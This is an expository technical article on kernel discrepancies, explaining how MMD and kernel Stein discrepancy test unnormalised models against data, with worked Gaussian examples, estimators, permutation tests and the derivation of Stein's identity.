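# Kernel Stein discrepancy and maximum mean discrepancy for comparing unnormalised models with data

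## Unnormalised models, scores, kernels and tests

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) measure how far a probability model is from a set of data. Researchers in statistics and machine learning use them when they cannot compute the usual measure, the probability that the model gives to the data. Some models give that probability only up to an unknown constant factor, and others produce samples but have no formula for probabilities. Both discrepancies are built from kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two data points are. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) dates the first kernel discrepancies to a little over twenty years ago and describes KSD, which was introduced in 2016, as an MMD whose kernel is adapted to the model.

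Below, p is the model, and the data x_1, ..., x_n are independent draws from an unknown distribution q.

### Models without a normalising constant

A probability density has to be non-negative and has to integrate to one. The raw output of a neural network need satisfy neither condition. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual repair: apply the exponential function to make the output positive, then divide by the integral over the whole space. The model then has the form

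p(x) = f(x)/Z, with Z = ∫ f(x) dx.

A model with density p(x) = f(x)/Z is unnormalised when f can be computed at any point but Z cannot. Z is the normalising constant, or partition function, and is the integral of f over all x, or the sum if the data are discrete. The same problem arises in Bayesian statistics, where f is the prior times the likelihood and Z is the probability of the observations averaged over the prior.

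Z is hard to compute because it has so many terms. For a model of d binary variables, such as the black and white pixels of an image, Z is the sum of f over all 2^d configurations. A hundred pixels give about 1.3 × 10^30 terms, which would take a computer adding a billion terms a second about forty trillion years. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^236 configurations. Some models have a structure that allows a shortcut, for instance when the variables interact only along a chain, but most interesting ones do not. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, point out that even approximating the likelihood of a graphical model (a model defined by a network of interacting variables) is often #P-complete, which puts it among counting problems at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. For continuous data, Z is an integral, and approximating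 it on a grid with ten points per axis requires evaluating f at 10^d points.

Without Z, two models cannot be ranked by likelihood. The log-likelihood of the sample is

Σ log p(x_i) = Σ log f(x_i) − n log Z,

and only the first sum is available. That sum is meaningless by itself: multiplying f by ten leaves p exactly as it was, yet raises the sum by n log 10. Estimating Z is possible, but the error in log Z enters n times. With 10,000 data points an error of 0.01 in log Z moves the total by 100, easily enough to reverse a ranking. Liu and colleagues add that the errors of the standard approximations are often large and hard to estimate, so a test based on them has no dependable error rate.

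### Testing a model against data

A goodness-of-fit test is a procedure for deciding whether a sample could have come from a given model. Penn State's *Lesson 16*, a page from a statistics course, works through a small case with the chi-square test. The model gives probability 0.60 to one category and 0.40 to the other, and a sample of 100 contains 53 and 47. The null hypothesis is that the model is right. The test statistic, a number that tends to be large when the null hypothesis is false, adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

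(53 − 60)²/60 + (47 − 40)²/40 = 2.04.

If the model is right, this statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples. The observed value is smaller, so the test does not reject the model.

The 5% is the level of the test, the rate at which the statistician is willing to reject a true null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one. Here it is about 0.15. Rejecting when the p-value is below the level is equivalent to rejecting when the statistic exceeds 3.84. Power is the rate at which the test rejects a false null hypothesis, and it depends on how wrong the model is, on the statistic and on the amount of data. If the sample had been ten times larger with the same proportions, the statistic would have been 20.4 and the test would have rejected.

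A failure to reject is weak evidence that a model fits, because a test with low power can also fail to reject a bad model. Liu and Gandy (2026) stress this point for kernel tests in particular in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. They also note that no model is exactly right, so a test will reject practically any model if the sample is large enough.

The chi-square test needs the expected count in each bin, which is n times the integral of p over that bin, so computing it requires Z. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also requires Z. Its statistic, sup_x |F_n(x) − F(x)|, is the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution function F_n and the model's F, and F(x) is the integral of p from minus infinity to x.

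Even if Z were known, these tests would still have difficulty in high dimensions. Chwialkowski, Strathmann and Gretton (2016) explain in *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit* that tests that divide the space into bins work well in low dimensions but lose much of their power as the dimension grows. They also review tests that compare Fourier transforms of the sample and the model, which require integrals that have a closed form for the Gaussian and a few other families.

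The tests so far are one-sample tests, which compare a sample of data with a formula for the model. A two-sample test compares draws x_1, ..., x_n from q with draws y_1, ..., y_m from p, and its null hypothesis is that p = q. It doesn't require a formula for p, but the second sample adds random variation. Liu and Gandy place energy-based and graphical models in the one-sample setting, and scientific simulators and other models that can only generate samples in the two-sample setting.

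### The score

Although Z is out of reach, the slope of the log density is not. The score of the model is the gradient of log p with respect to the data point, and one line shows that Z drops out:

s_p(x) = ∇ log p(x) = ∇ log f(x) − ∇ log Z = ∇ log f(x).

Z is the same at every x, so the gradient of log Z is zero. The score is a vector with one entry per coordinate, and it points in the direction where the log density rises fastest. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², f(x) = exp(−(x − m)²/(2σ²)) and the score is −(x − m)/σ², which does not involve the normalising constant σ√(2π). For a neural network, the score can be computed by automatic differentiation, using the same software that computes gradients in training.

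Discarding Z loses no information in principle, as Song and Kingma (2021) explain in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*. If two log densities have the same gradient everywhere, they differ by a constant, and that constant must be zero because both densities integrate to one. This doesn't establish how well a finite sample can distinguish two densities by their scores. The score also requires continuous data. For discrete data such as binary pixels, where there is no gradient, it can be replaced by ratios such as f(x′)/f(x), in which Z also cancels.

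Statisticians also use the word "score" for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ. That gradient involves Z, because changing θ changes Z. Song and Kingma show that the term Z adds is an average under the model, which normally has to be estimated from draws. Such models are therefore awkward to train, even though their score in the data point is easy to compute. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood* (Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues, 2025) still describes Z as the central difficulty of maximum-likelihood training, and proposes learning it as an additional parameter.

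### What each kind of model makes computable

An energy-based model defines p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where the energy E is low at probable points. E can be almost any network for which Z is finite, and this freedom is the attraction of the approach. The score is −∇E(x). Samples are harder to get. The standard tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves a point at random in such a way that its distribution gradually approaches p. One version, Langevin sampling, repeats the step

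x_{t+1} = x_t + (ε²/2) s_p(x_t) + ε z_t,

with z_t fresh Gaussian noise and ε a small step size. Song and Kingma note that the draws are guaranteed to follow p only in the limit of tiny steps and infinitely many of them, and that a run long enough to come close can be expensive.

A normalising flow avoids the unknown constant by construction. It draws z from a simple density p_0, usually a Gaussian, and passes it through an invertible map T, so that x = T(z). The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact density:

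p(x) = p_0(T⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of T⁻¹ at x. The determinant corrects for stretching. If T doubles all lengths on a line, it spreads the same probability over twice the distance and the density halves. A flow thus provides the density, the score and samples. In return, as Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, explains, every map in it has to be invertible with a determinant that is practical to compute.

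A model with an exact likelihood still needs another measure of fit. Likelihood is enough to rank two flows, but not to judge whether the better one is good, because the highest attainable average log-likelihood depends on the unknown q.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) provides only samples. Its generator turns random noise into data points and is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish those points from real data. *Time-dependent density estimation using binary classifiers* (2025) notes that the noise typically has few dimensions and that a GAN cannot be used to evaluate the density. When the noise has fewer dimensions than the data, the samples lie on a lower-dimensional surface in the data space, so p has no density on that space.

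Diffusion models generate data by removing noise step by step. They have no closed-form likelihood, according to *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025), but many of them learn an approximation to the score.

| Model | Density | Score | Samples | Discrepancy it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based model, Bayesian posterior | Up to Z | Exact | Through MCMC, at a cost | KSD directly; MMD after sampling |
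| Normalising flow | Exact | Exact | Direct | KSD and MMD |
| GAN, simulator | None | None | Direct | MMD |
| Diffusion model | No closed form | Learned approximation | Iterative | MMD; KSD only against the learned score |

### Kernels and the function whose averages differ most

A simple way to compare two distributions is to choose a function g and compare its average under each. With g(x) = x this compares the means. A single function can easily miss a difference, so one takes a whole class G of functions and looks for the member whose averages differ most:

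D(p, q) = sup over g in G of |E_q g(X) − E_p g(X)|.

Here E_q and E_p are averages under q and p. A distance of this form is called an integral probability metric, and the class G determines which metric it is. If G contains the functions that equal one up to some point t and zero beyond it, D is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. If G contains all functions whose slope is at most one in absolute value, D is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

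The function class G can be too small or too large. If it contains only g(x) = x, it cannot separate two distributions with equal means. If it contains all functions with values between zero and one, it includes a function that is one at the n data points and zero everywhere else. This function's average is one over the sample and zero under any continuous model, so even a perfect model would appear as far from the data as possible. A useful class is rich enough to separate different distributions, but its functions must not change abruptly between neighbouring points, and kernels supply such classes.

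A kernel k(x, y) is a symmetric function of two points that is also positive definite: for any points z_1, ..., z_m and any weights w_1, ..., w_m, the double sum Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j k(z_i, z_j) is never negative. The most common example is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2ℓ²).

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2ℓ²)), equals 1 when the points x and y coincide, 0.61 when they are ℓ apart and 0.01 when they are 3ℓ apart. The user chooses ℓ, which is called the length-scale or bandwidth. The inverse multi-quadric kernel, (ℓ² + ‖x − y‖²)^(−β) with β > 0, decreases much more slowly with distance.

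Fixing one argument of the kernel gives a function k(·, z), which for the Gaussian kernel is a bump centred at z. Weighted sums of such bumps, together with their limits, make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k. A Hilbert space is a space with an inner product, and so with lengths and angles, that contains the limits of its convergent sequences. For g = Σ a_i k(·, z_i) the squared length is ‖g‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(z_i, z_j), which positive definiteness keeps from being negative. The inner product is defined so that

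g(x) = ⟨g, k(·, x)⟩

for every g in the space. This is the reproducing property: evaluating g at a point is the same as taking its inner product with the bump at that point.

The property has two consequences. First, length limits roughness. For the Gaussian kernel, the reproducing property and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality give

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ ‖g‖ √(2 − 2k(x, y)).

A function of length one can therefore change by at most about 0.1 between two points that are ℓ/10 apart. The unit ball of the RKHS (all g with ‖g‖ ≤ 1) excludes the erratic functions that would make even a perfect model appear to fit badly. Second, the average of g over the data becomes an inner product, ⟨g, (1/n) Σ k(·, x_i)⟩. An inner product with a fixed vector is largest when the unit-length function g points in the same direction as that vector, so the search over infinitely many functions reduces to a formula in values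 of k.

MMD is the integral probability metric whose function class is this unit ball. Liu, Mackey and Oates (2026) observe in *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* that most standard integral probability metrics, including MMD, require integration under the model to obtain E_p g(X), and so cannot be computed exactly for the models they study. The usual remedy for MMD is to replace E_p g(X) with an average over draws from p. KSD uses the score to construct functions whose average under p is zero, which leaves only the average over the data to estimate.

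## Maximum mean discrepancy: comparing a model with data through samples (2006 to 2015)

The first papers on MMD compared two samples, with no model involved. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) brought together results from 2006 onwards. Its motivating problems included checking whether gene-expression data from two laboratories are similar enough to pool, and finding which fields of two databases correspond. The same method can compare a model with data if draws y_1, ..., y_m from the model serve as the second sample.

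### From the largest difference to three averages

Written out for the unit ball of the RKHS, the definition of MMD is

MMD(p, q) = sup over ‖g‖ ≤ 1 of (E_p g(Y) − E_q g(X)).

No absolute value is needed, because whenever g is in the unit ball, so is −g. Three steps turn the supremum into something computable.

1. By the reproducing property, g(y) = ⟨g, k(·, y)⟩. Averaging both sides over p gives E_p g(Y) = ⟨g, μ_p⟩, where μ_p = E_p k(·, Y). The function μ_p is the mean embedding of p, and its value at a point t is the average similarity between t and a draw from the model. It exists if the average of √k(Y, Y) is finite, which holds for every bounded kernel.
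2. The difference between the two averages is therefore ⟨g, μ_p − μ_q⟩. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this is at most ‖μ_p − μ_q‖ when ‖g‖ ≤ 1, and it reaches that value when g points in the direction of μ_p − μ_q. Hence MMD(p, q) = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖, the distance between the two mean embeddings.
3. Squaring the distance gives ⟨μ_p, μ_p⟩ + ⟨μ_q, μ_q⟩ − 2⟨μ_p, μ_q⟩. Since ⟨k(·, x), k(·, y)⟩ = k(x, y), each inner product is an average of the kernel over pairs of independent points:

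MMD²(p, q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

with X and X′ drawn from q, and Y and Y′ from p. The formula adds the average similarity within the data to the average similarity within the model, and subtracts twice the average similarity between them.

The function that attains the supremum is called the witness function and is proportional to μ_p(t) − μ_q(t). It is positive where the model puts too much probability and negative where it puts too little, after smoothing by the kernel. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a Gaussian p and a Laplace q with the same mean and variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so the witness function is negative in the centre and in both tails, and positive in between.

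### Kernels for which zero means equal

If p = q then MMD is zero, but the converse holds only for some kernels. The simplest kernel for which it fails is the linear kernel k(x, y) = x·y. Its mean embedding is μ_p(t) = t·E_p Y, so MMD is the distance between the two means. Under this kernel, a normal distribution with variance 1 and one with variance 100 have an MMD of zero if they have the same mean. A polynomial kernel of degree two also compares variances, but still gives zero for distributions that differ only in higher moments. *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2016) notes that every polynomial kernel of finite degree gives an MMD of zero for some pairs of different distributions.

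A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only for equal distributions. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, found a simple criterion for bounded, continuous kernels that depend only on x − y. For these,

MMD²(p, q) = ∫ |φ_p(ω) − φ_q(ω)|² dΛ(ω),

where φ_p(ω) = E_p exp(iω·Y) is the characteristic function of p, a Fourier transform that determines the distribution completely. The weight Λ is the Fourier transform of the kernel. The kernel is characteristic exactly when the support of Λ is the whole space, so that no band of frequencies goes unweighted. Gaussian, Laplace and inverse multi-quadric kernels satisfy the condition. The kernel cos(x − y) does not: its weight sits on the frequencies 1 and −1, so any two distributions that agree there have an MMD of zero.

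Even a characteristic kernel can give a very small value for distributions that are far from equal. The weight of a Gaussian kernel falls off rapidly with frequency, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that differences at high enough frequency make MMD as small as one likes. For example, let p be the standard normal density and let q have density p(x)(1 + sin ωx), a bell curve with ripples. With a Gaussian kernel of length-scale 1,

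MMD² = (exp(−ω²/3) − exp(−ω²)) / (2√3).

This is 0.10 at ω = 1 and 0.00007 at ω = 5. In both cases, turning one distribution into the other would require moving about 30% of the probability.

Some insensitivity of this kind is unavoidable. *Tests for multivariate normality* (Ebner and Henze, 2020) cites a theorem of Janssen that any test of this general type has nearly flat power except in a finite number of directions. Gretton and colleagues give a more concrete example, in which q picks at random from 10,000 points drawn from p. A sample of 100 from q has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats, in which case it is indistinguishable from a sample from p. The kernel determines which differences a test can find with the data available, so later work learns the kernel or combines several.

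### A Gaussian example

Let the data distribution be N(μ, 1), the model N(0, 1) and the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). If D is normal with mean a and variance v, then

E exp(−D²/2) = (1 + v)^(−1/2) exp(−a²/(2(1 + v))).

The difference between two independent data points has mean 0 and variance 2, so E k(X, X′) = 1/√3, and E k(Y, Y′) is the same. The difference between a data point and a model draw has mean μ and variance 2, so E k(X, Y) = exp(−μ²/6)/√3. Together these give

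MMD² = (2/√3)(1 − exp(−μ²/6)).

For small shifts this grows like 0.19μ². It is about 0.56 at μ = 2 and then levels off at 1.15, because once the two distributions hardly overlap the cross term is practically zero. A wider kernel moves the plateau further out and lowers the values for small shifts:

| Shift μ | MMD² with length-scale 1 | MMD² with length-scale 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
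| 2 | 0.56 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 1.15 | 1.96 |

An MMD value therefore means little unless we know the kernel. With a length-scale of 1, two models whose means are off by 10 and 30 get practically the same value, so MMD cannot rank them.

### Estimating MMD from two samples

Replacing each average by an average over the samples gives the unbiased estimator:

MMD²_u = Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j)/(n(n − 1)) + Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j)/(m(m − 1)) − 2 Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j)/(nm).

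The sums within each sample leave out the pairs of a point with itself, which makes them U-statistics. The biased estimator keeps those pairs and divides by n² and m² instead, so its sums are V-statistics. It is the exact squared MMD between the two samples, so it is never negative, whereas the unbiased estimator can be. Its bias is upward and equals 0.42(1/n + 1/m) in the Gaussian example. With 100 points in each sample, the bias is 0.0085, as much as a true shift of about 0.2 would add.

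Both estimators need the kernel at every pair of points, so the number of kernel evaluations grows as (n + m)². Two samples of 10,000 require about 200 million. For a bounded kernel, the error of the estimated MMD shrinks as n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2) whatever the dimension of the data. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* proves that under mild conditions no estimator can have a better rate. A rate that does not depend on dimension does not guarantee power, because the MMD to be detected may be tiny. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, point out that a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels works reasonably well for simple, aligned images such as handwritten digits, but would need a huge number of samples to detect a change of content in natural photographs.

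### The permutation test

A test also needs a threshold. Gretton and colleagues derive one that holds for every distribution. With n = m and a kernel between zero and one, the test rejects when the biased estimate of MMD, not squared, exceeds

√(2/n) · (1 + √(2 log(1/α))),

where α is the level. At n = 100 and a level of 5% the threshold is 0.49. In the Gaussian example the true MMD reaches that value only at a shift of about 1.2, while a standard comparison of two means would detect a shift of 0.4 with 80% power. The bound covers the worst case, and its authors call it conservative.

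The large-sample distribution of the estimate gives a sharper threshold. When p = q, the unbiased estimate multiplied by the sample size converges to a weighted sum of terms Z_l² − 1, where the Z_l are independent standard normal variables. The weights depend on both the kernel and the unknown distribution, and are hard to find. Wei and colleagues describe the permutation test as the usual way round this:

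1. Compute the estimate t_0 from the data and the model draws.
2. Pool all n + m points, pick n of them at random and label them "data". Label the rest "model".
3. Recompute the estimate with the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, for example 999, to obtain t_1, ..., t_B.
5. The p-value is (1 + the number of t_b that are at least t_0)/(B + 1). Reject if it is at most α.

If p = q and all the points are independent, the original labels are as arbitrary as the shuffled ones, so t_0 is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values. The test therefore falsely rejects with probability at most α at any sample size. The kernel values need computing only once, because relabelling changes only which sum each value goes into.

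### Sampling an unnormalised model

The estimators and the test don't use the normalising constant Z, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual way to sample from an unnormalised model, doesn't need it either. The difficulty is now running the chain long enough, rather than computing an integral.

Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, used MMD in this way for model criticism, which means looking for aspects of the data that a fitted model misrepresents. The analyst normally has to choose a statistic for each suspected fault. Lloyd and Ghahramani instead obtained the statistic from the maximisation in MMD, and used the witness function to identify the faults.

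One of their models was a restricted Boltzmann machine, an energy-based model that connects a layer of pixels to a layer of hidden binary units. They trained it on handwritten digits and generated 3,000 images. For each image they started a Markov chain at a random training image and ran 1,000 Gibbs updates, which redraw some of the units given the others, so the full sample took three million updates. They then reduced the images to two dimensions with principal component analysis and tested each digit separately. Every p-value was below 0.001. The images at the peaks of the witness function, where the model puts too much probability, included a 2 and a 3 that looked much alike.

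Lloyd and Ghahramani then trained 1,500 networks from different random seeds and took one image from each, to check that they had not just trained one unlucky network. The p-values were again all below 0.001, and the peaks showed images of the wrong digit, such as a 0 generated as a 7. A deep belief network, which stacks several such layers, made almost no mistakes of this kind but still failed the test on most digits. Its 2s, 3s, 7s and 8s had strokes that faded in and out.

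These tests examine the model and the sampler together, so a rejection may mean that the chain had not converged. Conversely, if the chain starts from training images and moves too little, its samples stay close to real data and make a poor model look good.

A simpler example in the same paper shows that MMD with a smooth kernel can miss outliers. Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light include two extreme outliers. When Lloyd and Ghahramani fitted a normal distribution to all 66, the outliers inflated its variance, and a test comparing the data with 1,000 draws from the model gave a p-value below 0.001. The witness function showed that the model put too little probability in the centre and too much on either side. When they refitted the distribution without the two outliers but still tested it against all the data, the p-value rose to about 0.5, even though the outliers are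 practically impossible under the new model. Two points out of 66 contribute little to an average of a smooth, bounded function, so MMD is poor at detecting rare but gross errors.

### How many model draws to take

Chwialkowski and colleagues list two drawbacks of this kind of model criticism: it requires samples from the model, and it is unclear how many to draw. Drawing too few reduces the power of the test, and drawing too many wastes computation. The number of data points, n, is usually fixed, while the number of model samples, m, is limited only by the computation needed to draw them.

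For a long time the theory did not cover this case well. Gretton and colleagues had derived the null distribution for unequal samples on the assumption that n/m approaches a positive constant, and methods for choosing a kernel mostly assumed n = m. Wei and colleagues removed both restrictions in December 2025. They scale the estimate by the smaller sample size rather than by the total, and obtain a limit that holds even if one sample becomes vastly larger than the other, for example m = n². When p = q their result amounts to

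MMD²_u ≈ (1/n + 1/m) Σ_l λ_l (Z_l² − 1),

where the weights λ_l do not depend on the sample sizes. The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore proportional to 1/n + 1/m. Compared with m = n, an unlimited supply of model draws cuts it by half, and no more. (The paper's text applies the factor of two to the variance, but by its own limit formula the variance falls by a factor of four.)

In the Gaussian example, the MMD² estimate from n data points and m draws has a standard deviation of about 0.38(1/n + 1/m) under the null hypothesis. With 100 data points, this is 0.0077 for 100 draws and 0.0042 for 1,000. A shift of 0.3 makes MMD² equal to 0.017, which is 2.2 standard deviations with 100 draws and 4.1 with 1,000. Increasing m from n to 8n reduces the standard deviation by 44%, out of a possible 50%, but multiplies the number of kernel evaluations by about 20.

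Wei and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a much smaller set of 2,031 images. They trained a neural-network kernel on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10.1 and up to 8,000 from CIFAR-10. With eight times as many CIFAR-10 images, the new procedure, which kept the 1:8 ratio in each training batch and in the test, had a power of 0.999. A procedure that used equal numbers in both had a power of 0.82. The gain comes from both a better-trained kernel and a larger test sample, so it doesn't measure the value of extra draws alone. The experiment also used only real photographs. Draws from a Markov chain are correlated, so 8,000 of them can carry much less information than 8,000 independent images.

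### When the model's average has a formula

No draws are needed if the average of the kernel under the model has a closed form. The data then enter through their sample, and the model through exact integrals:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, x_j) − (2/n) Σ_i E_p k(x_i, Y) + E_p k(Y, Y′).

For the standard normal model and the kernel of the Gaussian example, E_p k(x, Y) = exp(−x²/4)/√2 and E_p k(Y, Y′) = 1/√3.

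Baringhaus and Henze had arrived at this statistic in 1988, eighteen years before the first papers on MMD, as a way to test whether data in several dimensions are normal. Their method standardises the data by the sample mean and covariance, then integrates the squared difference between the characteristic functions of the sample and of the normal distribution, with a Gaussian weight. This weight gives the integral a closed form, which Ebner and Henze give for any dimension. Ebner, Edelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Analysis of Gaussian Integral Operators Arising in BHEP Tests*, identify the statistic as n times the biased squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel.

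Even the weights of this test's null distribution are now available. Two of the test's developers wrote in 1990 that a closed form seemed out of reach, and until recently researchers had accurate values only in a few low dimensions. In October 2026 Ebner and colleagues characterised the weights as solutions of explicit equations, for every dimension and every fixed kernel width. The result does not directly cover the popular version of the test in which the kernel narrows as the sample grows.

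A typical unnormalised model has no such formula. Its kernel average at a data point x is

E_p k(x, Y) = (1/Z) ∫ k(x, y) f(y) dy,

which contains Z and adds another integral of the same difficulty for every data point.

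## Stein's identity and the kernel Stein discrepancy: why the normalising constant drops out (1972 to 2016)

KSD needs neither draws from the model nor integrals over it, because it uses only functions whose average under the model is zero. Charles Stein introduced the method for making such functions in 1972 to study the central limit theorem, and in 2016 two groups combined it with kernels to measure how well a model fits data.

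### Stein's identity

Stein wanted to bound the error made by treating a sum of random variables as normal. He started from a property of the standard normal distribution: if Y is standard normal, then

E[g′(Y) − Y g(Y)] = 0

for every smooth function g that does not grow too fast. Taking g(y) = y gives E Y² = 1, and g(y) = y³ gives E Y⁴ = 3 E Y² = 3. Only the standard normal distribution satisfies the equation for all such g, so the size of E[g′(X) − X g(X)] indicates how far a variable X is from normal.

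To bound the error for a particular function u, Stein's method solves g′(x) − x g(x) = u(x) − E u(Y) for g. Averaging both sides over X gives

E[g′(X) − X g(X)] = E u(X) − E u(Y).

The right side is the error, and we can bound the left side using only properties of X and g. For decades mathematicians used Stein's method to prove theorems, and nobody needed to compute the largest value of the left side for a given dataset.

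The term −x is the score of the standard normal density. Replacing it with the score of another density p gives the Stein operator on the real line:

(T_p g)(x) = g′(x) + s_p(x) g(x).

Stein's identity states that E_p (T_p g)(Y) = 0. The proof is integration by parts. Since s_p = p′/p,

E_p (T_p g)(Y) = ∫ (g′ + g p′/p) p dx = ∫ (g′p + g p′) dx = ∫ (g p)′ dx,

and the last integral is the difference between the limits of g(x)p(x) at the two ends of the line. The identity therefore holds when g(x)p(x) tends to zero at both ends. On the whole line this is a mild condition, because a bounded g is enough for any density that vanishes at infinity.

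The condition can fail when the data have a boundary. For example, the exponential density p(x) = exp(−x) for x > 0 has score −1. The integral of (g p)′ from zero to infinity is −g(0), so the identity holds only for functions g with g(0) = 0.

In d dimensions g becomes a vector-valued function with components g_1, ..., g_d, and the operator is

(T_p g)(x) = s_p(x)·g(x) + Σ_i ∂g_i(x)/∂x_i.

Multiplying T_p g by p gives the divergence of the vector field p g. By the divergence theorem, the integral of this divergence over a large box equals the flow of p g out through the box's surface, so Stein's identity holds if that flow tends to zero as the box grows. In their 2026 monograph on Stein's method, Liu and colleagues prove that the identity holds on the whole space if g is differentiable and the averages of |g| and |T_p g| under p are finite.

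Gorham and Mackey (2015), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Stein's Method*, derived the same operator from Langevin sampling. They used an idea that Barbour and Götze had developed around 1990. If a random process leaves p unchanged and starts from p, the average of any function u stays constant over time. For a small Langevin step of size ε from x, the expected change in u is approximately

(ε²/2)(s_p(x)·∇u(x) + Σ_i ∂²u(x)/∂x_i²).

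The average of this expression under p must be zero, and the bracket is T_p g with g = ∇u.

In both derivations p enters T_p only through its score, so the operator can be computed without Z.

### Control functionals: a kernel for functions with average zero

*Control Functionals for Monte Carlo Integration* (Oates, Girolami and Chopin, 2014) was the first work to combine Stein's identity with an RKHS. Its purpose was to estimate an average E_p u(Y) accurately from few draws of p, rather than to test models. The motivation was models that take so much computation to simulate that only a small sample is practical. The plain average of u over n draws has a mean squared error proportional to 1/n.

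An old remedy is to subtract a function ψ with E_p ψ(Y) = 0. The average of u − ψ has the same expected value as the average of u, but varies less if ψ resembles u. By Stein's identity, ψ = T_p g meets this condition for any suitable g. Earlier authors had taken g from low-degree polynomials, which can reduce the variance only by a constant factor. Oates and colleagues let the components of g range over an RKHS, fitted ψ to u on part of the sample, and averaged u − ψ over the rest. They proved that the mean squared error of this estimate shrinks at least as fast as n^(−7/6), under conditions on the kernel and on u.

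Oates and colleagues also showed that the functions T_p g form an RKHS, and they gave its kernel in closed form. This kernel, h_p, is the Stein kernel from which KSD is built, and they proved that its average under p is zero in either argument. The formula for KSD was thus almost complete in 2014, but they assumed that their points came from p and wanted to know the average of u. When testing a model, the sample comes from an unknown q, and the question is whether q equals p.

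### A discrepancy from linear programming

Gorham and Mackey asked a question much closer to that one. Some Markov chain samplers save time by using only part of the data at each step, and as a result their draws never quite follow the intended distribution p. Standard diagnostics presume that the chain eventually reaches p, so they miss this error. Gorham and Mackey measured it with the Stein discrepancy

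S(q, p) = sup over g in G of |E_q (T_p g)(X)|.

This is an integral probability metric over the functions T_p g. The usual second term, E_p (T_p g)(Y), is zero by Stein's identity, so only the average over the sample remains.

Gorham and Mackey took G from the classical theory, requiring that g and its derivative be at most one in size and that the derivative change at a rate of at most one. They enforced these conditions, which apply at infinitely many points, only at the sample points and between pairs of points joined by an edge in a graph. The shortest path in this graph between any two points is at most twice the straight-line distance, and for a fixed dimension the number of edges is proportional to n. The maximisation then separates into d linear programs, one per coordinate. Its value is never below the original discrepancy and exceeds it by at most a factor that depends on the dimension.

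In one experiment the model was N(0, 1). For n draws from the model, the discrepancy fell roughly as n^(−0.52). For draws from a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance one, it levelled off above zero. A second experiment used the discrepancy to choose the step size of an approximate Langevin sampler. Effective sample size, a standard diagnostic based on the correlation between successive draws, was highest at the largest step tested, 0.05, which produced draws that were far too spread out. The Stein discrepancy was lowest at 0.005, the step size whose draws most closely resembled the target.

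The computation was slow for such small samples. In a problem with six predictors and 1,000 points, building the graph took 1.3 seconds and solving each coordinate's linear program took 12 seconds. Chwialkowski and colleagues considered it a more serious obstacle to testing that nobody knew how the discrepancy behaves in large samples when the model is right, so it did not provide p-values. Gorham and Mackey proved that a discrepancy tending to zero implies convergence to p in Wasserstein distance, but in several dimensions their proof covered only densities whose logarithm is strongly concave, which rules out models with several modes.

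### The closed form

Chwialkowski and colleagues and Liu and colleagues removed the linear program independently, in papers that appeared in the same 2016 conference proceedings. Both took G to be the unit ball of an RKHS, as in MMD. Each component g_i belongs to the RKHS of the base kernel k, and ‖g‖² = Σ_i ‖g_i‖² is at most one. The definition is

KSD(q, p) = sup over ‖g‖ ≤ 1 of (E_q (T_p g)(X) − E_p (T_p g)(Y)) = sup over ‖g‖ ≤ 1 of E_q (T_p g)(X).

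The model term vanishes for every g, and therefore also in the supremum. No draws from p are needed, and Z does not appear.

The supremum has a closed form for the same reason as in MMD.

1. By the reproducing property, g_i(x) = ⟨g_i, k(·, x)⟩. For a smooth kernel the derivative is also an inner product: ∂g_i(x)/∂x_i = ⟨g_i, ∂k(·, x)/∂x_i⟩.
2. Adding these up over the coordinates gives (T_p g)(x) = ⟨g, ξ_p(x)⟩, where ξ_p(x) = s_p(x) k(·, x) + ∇_x k(·, x). This is a vector of d functions in the RKHS.
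3. Averaging over the data gives E_q (T_p g)(X) = ⟨g, E_q ξ_p(X)⟩. Under the constraint ‖g‖ ≤ 1 its largest value is ‖E_q ξ_p(X)‖, which it attains when g points in the direction of E_q ξ_p(X).
4. Squaring this length turns it into an average over two independent data points X and X′:

KSD²(q, p) = E ⟨ξ_p(X), ξ_p(X′)⟩ = E h_p(X, X′).

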